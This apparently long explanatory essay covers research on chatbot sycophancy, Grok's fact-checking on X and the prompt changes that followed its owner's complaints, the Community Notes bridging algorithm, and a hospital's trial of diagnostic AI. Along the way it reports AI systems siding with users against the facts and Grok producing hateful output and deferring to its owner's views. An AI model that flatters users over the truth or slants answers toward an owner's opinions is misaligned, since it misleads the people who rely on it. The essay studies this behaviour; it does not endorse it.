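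Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions: the default, a system prompt that put accuracy first, and two that asked for mild or strong sycophancy. By default, the model sided with the user's stated view on 72% to 80% of questions with two possible answers, where a neutral model would average 50%. When users said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

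They also asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had a simulated user keep pressing for a wrong answer:

| Instructions | Correct after pressure | Correct on ordinary knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| None (default) | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Mild sycophancy | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strong sycophancy | 8.7% | 53.6% |

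The last column hardly changes, which suggests that the instructions left the model's knowledge alone and altered what it would keep saying to someone who objected. A paragraph of text was enough to do this, and a developer could add the accurate version tomorrow. Users' reactions may make that unattractive. (Results obtained through a programming interface, as researchers often obtain them, may also differ from what people see in the app, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports.)

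### How people rate the chatbot that agrees

The largest body of evidence concerns personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than the humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A Reddit forum's opinion doesn't establish what is morally right, but the pattern held when the researchers used other people's judgments.

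Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, people trusted the same advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed their judgment just as much.

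These differences are hard to attribute to flattery alone, because the study had no neutral chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the paper's preprint that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked being scolded. Criticism may also have made them more willing to apologise, so flattery may account for only part of the gap in willingness to apologise.

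Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) used better comparison groups in a study of political opinions, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which included three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

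Short conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the validating chatbots more and chose them when they could. They also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. To separate the effects of facts and validation, the third experiment had some chatbots supply information and others only validate or object. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversations.

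Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, an accurate version and two deliberately sycophantic ones. To avoid an extreme contrast between flattery and hostility, they instructed the accurate version to stay respectful and not to disagree for the sake of it. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the accurate version scored 3.7 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the default. Participants also rated it the least respectful of the four. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default, so extra flattery seems to benefit a developer little once a model is already agreeable. In a separate experiment with 198 people, all four versions helped participants improve their emails by about the same amount.

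Based on these ratings, a developer who compared the versions by user satisfaction, as OpenAI did in its A/B test, would have discarded the accurate one. That doesn't mean the participants preferred falsehoods. Whether to adopt a four-day week is a contested question with no agreed answer, and Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other questions that the participants never saw. Their instructions also changed the model's manner, not only its willingness to disagree.

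### Why someone who wants the truth may mark it down

An economic model shows that vanity, the obvious explanation, isn't necessary. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro use the model to explain why newspapers slant the news toward what readers already believe. Readers in the model want only accuracy, but they don't know how good the newspaper is, and they judge it partly by whether its reports are plausible.

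Suppose a tenant is 80% sure that the landlord must return a deposit, and asks a chatbot. The tenant thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or worthless, in which case it is right half the time. A good chatbot will agree with the tenant if the tenant is right and the chatbot gets it right, or if both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A worthless one agrees with probability 0.5. Since the two kinds were equally likely to begin with, the chance that a chatbot that agrees is good is

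0.74/(0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 60%.

A good chatbot disagrees with probability 0.26, so if the chatbot disagrees, the chance that it is good is

0.26/(0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 34%.

The tenant has made no mistake. Someone who is fairly sure of a fact should think less of a source that denies it, just as most people would trust a map less if it misplaced their own street. The penalty grows with the user's confidence. A user who was 50% sure wouldn't penalise a chatbot for disagreeing, while one who was 95% sure would give a chatbot that disagreed a 22% chance of being good.

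The disagreement also lowers the tenant's confidence about the deposit, from 80% to about 63% by the same method. The tenant may still press the thumbs-down button, even though the correction has worked.

Finding out later who was right, for instance when a tribunal rules on the deposit, helps the tenant tell a good chatbot from a worthless one. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and a good chatbot is right with probability 0.9 and a worthless one with probability 0.5. After a correct answer, the chance that the chatbot is good is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. After a wrong answer, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. Whether the chatbot agreed with the tenant no longer affects these estimates.

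| What the tenant knows | Chance that the chatbot is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| It agreed, and nobody has ruled | 60% |
| It disagreed, and nobody has ruled | 34% |
| Its answer proved right | 64% |
| Its answer proved wrong | 17% |

Now suppose a developer wants only to be trusted, and its chatbot really is good. The chatbot concludes that this tenant is wrong, which is correct about 69% of the time in such cases (0.18/0.26). If tenants never learn the outcome, agreeing anyway earns the developer a reputation of 60%, while the honest answer earns 34%. If they always learn it, the honest answer earns 50% on average and agreeing earns 31%. Assuming that tenants take each answer at face value, honesty becomes the better policy once they learn the outcome in more than about 58% of cases. Tenants can learn the outcome of a deposit dispute because tribunals rule on them, but people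 increasingly ask chatbots questions that nobody rules on, such as whether they were in the right in a quarrel with their sister.

Thumbs-up data is particularly poor feedback in this respect because users generally press the button right after reading the answer, before they know any outcome. A developer who asked for the rating a month later would get results closer to the lower rows of the table, at least on questions that have outcomes. OpenAI moved some way toward this when it said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

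Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) assumes that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. On that assumption, feedback does much less good, because readers weren't looking for accuracy. Competition doesn't necessarily help either, because when readers disagree with one another, rival newspapers divide them up and slant toward each group. Someone who read several papers could still piece together a balanced account. A chatbot with a profile of each user could slant its answers toward each one separately, and users would have no other version to compare.

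Some people would rather not hear the answer at all. *Information Avoidance* (2017), a review of research in economics and psychology by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, describes investors who check their portfolios less often when markets fall, and people at risk of Huntington's disease who decline a test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Such avoidance would be very hard to detect in chatbot use, because a user who never asks the question has no answer to rate.

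The experiments support both models of slanted news. Rathje and colleagues' participants took agreement as a sign that a chatbot was unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often called flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers would reason in roughly this way. But people's enjoyment depended more on validation than on information, which fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's model better. Later feedback on the facts should make people less likely to penalize a chatbot for disagreeing if they do so because they suspect bias, but it may have little effect on someone who just likes being told they're right.

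Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user, one who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make that user very confident in something false. This could happen even when the chatbot could not invent false claims and the user knew it might be sycophantic. Such a chatbot can still select which truths to state, as an early critic of *Truthful AI* had warned. This fits the finding that one-sided facts were what made political attitudes more extreme.

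### When people accept a correction

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, is the best evidence that people will listen to an AI that contradicts them. In the study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

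This is a large effect on beliefs that many psychologists had thought nearly immune to evidence. In a follow-up, the same three researchers varied the model's instructions and found that it failed to persuade people when it had to argue without facts. That is encouraging for truthful AI, because it suggests that people respond to what a chatbot tells them and not just to its fluency or manners.

In a later experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. But participants rated the version that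 argued for the conspiracy higher than the one that argued against it.

The findings on conspiracy theories and flattery are compatible, since the tenant in the example both changes their mind and thinks less of the chatbot. The people in these experiments were also paid to talk for a few minutes with a chatbot the researchers assigned to them. Ordinary users can close the window, and when Rathje and colleagues gave participants a choice, the participants chose the chatbot that agreed with them.

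## Fact-checking on X: Grok, its owner and Community Notes

Elon Musk controls both the social network X and Grok, the chatbot that X users ask to check one another's posts. He has publicly complained about some of Grok's answers, and new instructions for Grok have followed. An owner can have a chatbot's instructions rewritten overnight, while users who give it low ratings for disagreeing with them can only influence later training.

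Musk's company xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to all X users in December 2024, according to DW. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok beneath a post and get a public reply, usually in about a minute. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a bot from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs found in *Asking Grok* (2026) that most of Grok's replies reach few people besides the person who asked, and that about three-quarters of the users in their sample had called on it only once.

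### What Musk objected to and what xAI changed

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to avoid sources that named Musk or Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation, VentureBeat reported. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied in a post that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He later deleted the post, but the programmer Simon Willison quotes it.

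In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa to people who hadn't asked about it. Musk had often posted on the subject, so many people suspected him. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, according to a report carried by Techyes. The published prompt told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". It also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, Fortune (2025) reported.

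That wording reflects the reason xAI gives for its changes. The company says it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Musk believes that mainstream sources are slanted and that a chatbot that relies on them will repeat the slant.

In June, Grok told users that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two instructions, quoted by PolitiFact, telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The second instruction also required such claims to be well substantiated. When *The New York Times* tested the new prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. This doesn't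 strictly contradict the earlier answer, which was about deaths rather than the number of incidents, but it shows that the choice of measure can largely determine the answer.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Willison's first guess was that the new instructions had caused this. xAI apologised and blamed different instructions, which were to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these led Grok to put engaging the user above its "core values" and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread. Willison found that the instruction about offending people had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, so outsiders who relied on those prompts had an incomplete record. He also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that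 other companies' models don't become racist after a small change of prompt. If so, the fault lay partly in how xAI had trained the model.

xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Willison and others noticed that, before answering some controversial questions, it searched X for Musk's own posts. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, found that it did so only for certain questions, among them which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI confirmed the behaviour and explained it. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. On this account nobody had told Grok to consult Musk. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions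 of Grok.

The *Times* measured the overall shift by putting 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok under the successive prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

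This is good evidence that the instructions changed the answers, but not that the new answers were less true. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. There was no reference standard for judging which answer was truer, so in practice Musk's opinion was the standard.

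xAI's stated reason deserves some weight. News organisations do have slants, and the July instruction, read literally, distrusted the media's opinions rather than its reporting. The same passage also asked Grok to find sources representing all parties. But a company that was simply trying to correct for media bias would presumably test its changes on many questions, including ones where its owner liked the existing answer. The two fixes Musk promised in public each followed a single answer that he disliked.

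By May 2026, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was listing Grok among its own AI products in a securities filing. Its AI division, now called SpaceXAI, still keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts. Musk still does not fully control Grok's answers. In November 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) described Grok criticising its owner on his own network. Renault and colleagues also found that Grok, like Perplexity, was more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

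### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and the company presents as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. An encyclopedia can shape what people and other AI systems read for years, while a reply on X drops out of view within hours. Many of Grokipedia's articles began as copies of Wikipedia's.

The complaint about Wikipedia has some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites research that found bias in many of Wikipedia's articles on US politics, though the direction and strength of the bias changed over time. The paper also reviews earlier comparisons of the two encyclopedias, which found mostly left-leaning framing in both, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia and worse at citing its sources. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), the journalist Bill Adair says Grokipedia is good at finding details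 in obscure corners of the internet.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) is the largest comparison of politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, covering 1,614 Democrats and Republicans. Grokipedia's article read as if a more conservative author had written it than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. On both sites, the more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative the apparent author. This relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia, so the most liberal politicians got articles further to the left there. This pattern suggests that the difference between the parties does not come from a preference for one of them. Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent money got no extra help.

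Posztos's results are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Musk uses Grokipedia to reward his allies. They don't show which encyclopedia is more accurate, since Grokipedia may exaggerate the differences between politicians or Wikipedia may understate them.

Neglect has been a problem too. Researchers writing for Lawfare, whom Masnick and Moody quote at Techdirt, found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026. They tried to add SpaceX's June sale of shares to the public, and other users' requests to add the same fact were still waiting. An owner using Grokipedia to promote his businesses would probably not have left that out. Monakhova reported for the Russian business site RB.ru that reviews resumed in September.

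### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. In a first sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The gap was much smaller in a later version with 188 posts, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). There, the model Grok 3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. On those posts, Grok 3's verdict predicted a fact-checker's verdict about as well as another fact-checker's did, though neither was a very good predictor.

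Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third or so, they disagreed more mildly, with at least one of them giving less than a clear verdict. Wack and Warren found much more agreement when they had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts from early 2026. When that model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

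Two models can also agree because they draw on the same false reports. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a rumour spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Both companies' bots wrongly confirmed it, according to Al-Monitor (2025). DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found Grok's answers inaccurate and inconsistent. Grok gave the location of an AI-generated video of a bombed airport as Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different replies.

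Newer models can search the web, but that helps only if they find reliable sources. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models did poorly even with search and extended reasoning, but much better when the researchers gave them well-chosen evidence. The test was strict because the models had to match PolitiFact's exact grade, not just say true or false. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots repeated false claims even after it had published articles correcting them.

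### What readers do with the verdict

An early experiment showed that a fact-checker that is usually right about falsehoods can still mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

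Seeing these verdicts didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 percentage points when ChatGPT rated them false. Belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when ChatGPT gave an "unsure" verdict, perhaps because people took it as mild support. Human-written fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in the true ones.

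A fact-checker that can't recognise true claims would do a lot of harm on X. Wack and Warren examined the posts that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. If Grok is right, people who doubt a post are about as likely to be doubting an accurate one as a false one.

Later experiments were more encouraging. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. Readers don't seem to mind AI in general. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found in three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks worked just as well when people knew AI was involved. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) also found that correct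 AI verdicts helped both liberals and conservatives.

But trust in Grok splits by party. When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, but not to Perplexity. People who ask Grok for fact-checks on X are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. The split in trust may have little to do with accuracy. Someone who has read that Musk promised to fix an answer by morning has a reason to discount Grok's next answer, even if it is correct.

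### How far professional fact-checkers agree

All these studies use professional fact-checkers as the reference standard. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that this standard was unsound. They wrote that fact-checkers have no systematic rule for choosing statements. A politician's sentence may contain several claims, and the fact-checker decides whether to rate them separately or together. Some statements are predictions or claims about cause and effect, which nobody can simply look up. Uscinski and Butler thought that fact-checkers were treating political disagreements as matters of fact.

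Michelle Amazeen, who studies political communication, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from weak examples. She also pointed out that different organisations checking the same political advertisements nearly always agreed on whether the claims were accurate. That would be surprising if the method were as arbitrary as Uscinski and Butler suggested, though organisations can agree and still be wrong.

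Two later studies measured agreement and seem to contradict each other. In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had received a rating from both. On those, the ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

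A value of 0.52 puts the two organisations' agreement about halfway between chance and perfect, which is low for this kind of work. But *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee et al., 2023) found only one real conflict among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and the website Snopes had checked.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Lim used the organisations' graded scales, so a claim that one rated "half true" and another "mostly false" counted as a disagreement. Lee and colleagues set aside such small differences. Wack and Warren saw a similar effect in their own work when they had two people label 100 of Grok's replies as true, false, mixed or declined. The two agreed on 84% of all the replies, and on 99% of those that both labelled either true or false.

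The claims were different too. Lim studied what politicians said, which is often misleading without being plainly false. Snopes made its name checking rumours and hoaxes, and a hoax is usually just false. When most claims are false, agreement also comes cheaply. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's were true or mostly true. Two organisations that handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would still agree on

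0.11 × 0.29 + 0.89 × 0.71 ≈ 66%

of claims. So fact-checkers are a dependable standard for a faked photograph, and a much weaker one for a senator's account of the budget. The posts that people bring to Grok include plenty of both.

### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

X has a second system, in which no expert or owner gives the verdict. In Community Notes, which began in 2021, volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side decide what appears. X instead uses what its designers call a bridging algorithm, which looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. As *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) explains, the algorithm fits this formula to the ratings:

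predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The last term accounts for support that comes from shared politics. The remaining support, after allowing for lenient raters, goes into the note's helpfulness score, and only this score counts toward showing the note.

Suppose that a rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, that the overall mean is 0.3, and that no rater is more lenient than another. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right +1. Ten people rate each of two notes:

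| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 8 of 8 | 4 of 5 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of all raters | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the formula has to give 1 for the left and 0 for the right. It does so with a helpfulness of 0.2:

left: 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

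right: 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0.

Note B's average rating is 0.8 on both sides, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. X's documentation has given 0.4 as the usual threshold. Note B would therefore appear under the post and Note A wouldn't, although the same share of raters liked each note.

The real system estimates the viewpoints, leniency and helpfulness scores together, without asking anybody about their politics. It finds the numbers that best reproduce millions of ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. A note needs at least about ten ratings, and broader support than this example suggests.

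The algorithm measures agreement across viewpoints, not truth. If one side refuses to accept an accurate correction, it stays hidden, like Note A. A mistaken note can appear if both sides find it plausible. The notes that do appear seem reliable on at least one subject. X's Community Notes team cites a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But that figure doesn't show how many accurate notes never appeared.

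Community Notes is also slow and covers few posts. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, all of which someone had asked Grok to check, only 3.3% ended up with a visible note. Those notes took a median of 7.3 hours from the first request to Grok, whereas Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. X never displays notes that say a post is accurate, though volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on these posts and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading. Community Notes therefore can't currently help someone who doubts a true post, but X says it plans to make these notes eligible for display.

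### When Grok writes the notes

Volunteers have limited time, which restricts how many notes X can show. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own staff run AI systems that propose notes. The largest, SpaceXAI's Community Writer, drafts notes with two versions of Grok. By June 2026 it was producing 52% of all notes appearing on X, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The number of notes X displays each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are describing their own product, but they have released the software and X publishes the ratings.

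The effect on volunteers is less clear. In a working paper reported by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's arrival on X than expected from the earlier trend. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human ones. Those figures are consistent with AI notes either adding to human work or replacing it, since volunteers may skip a post that already has an AI note.

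Grok, made by Musk's company, now writes most visible notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear, which limits what an owner could do with the system. If SpaceXAI instructed Grok to write notes that favoured Musk's politics, raters on the other side would mark them down and the notes would look like Note A, with the sides reversed. Outsiders can also inspect the scoring program, and Wack and Warren found the exact line in it that hides notes confirming a post. By contrast, outsiders could not have found the lines behind the events of 8 July 2025 in the prompts that xAI had published.

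Omissions are harder to detect. X allows each AI writer a daily quota that depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that received enough ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500. The Community Writer therefore uses a model to predict which posts will earn a successful note, and deletes notes that are doing badly. This saves volunteers' time, but it can also lead the writer to avoid posts on which the two sides are least likely to agree, because an AI writer that corrects claims about a stolen election will keep a smaller quota than one that corrects fake photographs of sharks.

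## A hospital's trial of five diagnostic AI tools

Radiologists and patients have little to gain from a wrong reading of a scan, so hospitals show how much trouble a reference standard can cause even when almost everyone wants the truth. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a major US hospital for eleven months in 2019 while its managers tested five AI tools. Most of the 23 managers were radiologists who still read scans every day or week. All five tools had high published scores, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

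### The tools and their labels

These tools are image classifiers, not chatbots. Developers train them on scans labelled, for example, "malignant" or "benign", then test them on different labelled scans. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen scan labelled as diseased above a randomly chosen one labelled as healthy. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect match with the labels scores 1, even if the labels are wrong.

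| Tool | Task | Developers' labels | Reported score | Labels in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | Outline three regions of a tumour on an MRI scan | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | 0.79, 0.91, 0.84 (a measure of overlap) | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | Estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
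| Chest triage | Sort X-rays into 14 disease categories and move urgent ones up the queue | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammogram | Mark abnormal regions as malignant or benign | Biopsies within 120 days | 0.93 | One breast radiologist for most cases |
| Breast ultrasound | Place a lesion in one of four categories, from benign to probably malignant | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | One radiologist for most cases |

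Only one of the five tools, the ultrasound tool, came from a commercial vendor. Two were open-source, and research groups had built the other two, so salesmanship can't explain all the high scores.

At first the managers asked who had labelled the scans. One said she would trust the bone age tool more if its labels came from experienced paediatric radiologists rather than college students. After the disappointing pilots, the managers asked how those experts had reached their answers.

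The brain tumour tool's outlines included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour, errors that disagreement about labels doesn't excuse. Its developers had used clean research images, and the hospital's scans were messier. But when the managers projected an outline drawn by their own expert, they didn't like that either. Although it followed the department's protocol, they still disagreed about where the edges should go.

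The bone age tool's estimates differed from the radiologists', possibly because the tool was trained on a different method. Radiologists estimate skeletal age by comparing the X-ray with an atlas of reference images, and hospitals use different atlases. In the chest pilot, managers had to decide what counted as "abnormal". They relabeled an enlarged heart as normal, which changed how many patients the tool moved up the queue.

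The mammogram tool had outscored radiologists by 0.11. The managers discovered that those radiologists had judged each mammogram without seeing the patient's earlier images, because the developers wanted the tool and the radiologists to have the same information. In the clinic, failing to look at earlier images counts as malpractice. In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) write that these radiologists' opinions also served as the labels, whereas their 2021 paper lists biopsies. If the 2021 paper is right, the labels were sound, but the radiologists were tested at a disadvantage.

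For the two breast tools, the hospital's own test was weaker than the developers' in one respect, because it relied on a single radiologist's opinion for most cases. A tool that had learned from biopsies could therefore be marked wrong when it was right. One manager said that both the mammogram model and the radiologist were wrong in a lot of situations. Lebovitz and colleagues give the developers' scores but not those from the hospital's pilots, so it is hard to judge how much of the disappointment was due to the tools.

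### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge an expert can write down, such as "malignant" or "eleven years and four months". Know-how is the practised skill of reaching that conclusion. A breast radiologist compares this year's image with earlier ones, considers the patient's age and family history, asks for an ultrasound, and perhaps phones a colleague. A label records only the conclusion, leaving out these steps and any doubt the radiologist had.

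Know-how matters most when nobody can check the conclusion. If a patient never comes back, the diagnosis may have been right, or the patient may have recovered despite a wrong one or gone to another hospital. Radiologists therefore judge one another largely by whether they followed good practice, and a radiologist sued over a missed diagnosis can defend the case by showing that they did.

This doesn't mean that a tool has to work as radiologists do. One manager thought the mammogram tool made more use of the image's texture than people can, and if biopsies confirm its answers, it hardly matters that it doesn't consult colleagues. The distinction is more important for the brain tumour tool, because a biopsy doesn't establish where a tumour's edge is. Even there, part of the problem is missing information. The ultrasound tool received two cropped images and none of the patient's history, and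 a developer could add the history without reproducing anyone's skill.

### What the managers decided

The hospital chose three tools to explore further, those for brain tumours, bone age and chest triage. It did not take up the two breast tools, which had the best labels. The labels for the brain tumour and bone age tools were the least certain.

The managers compared each tool with what they already did. They had no agreed way to measure a brain tumour, and one of them called the current method "horrible", so almost anything would be an improvement. Chest triage only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, and they would still read every one. A manager was willing to accept false alarms as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases. For breast cancer, the pilots hadn't met the profession's demanding standard of biopsy or long-term follow-up. The ultrasound tool also took extra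 time because the physician had to draw boxes around each lesion. According to the 2023 article, the managers decided to work with the hospital's data scientists on a new breast cancer tool with better labels.

### What 80% agreement means

Suppose radiologists A and B read the same 100 scans. Each calls 30 of them positive, and they give the same verdict on 80:

| | B says positive | B says negative |
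|---|---|---|
| A says positive | 20 | 10 |
| A says negative | 10 | 60 |

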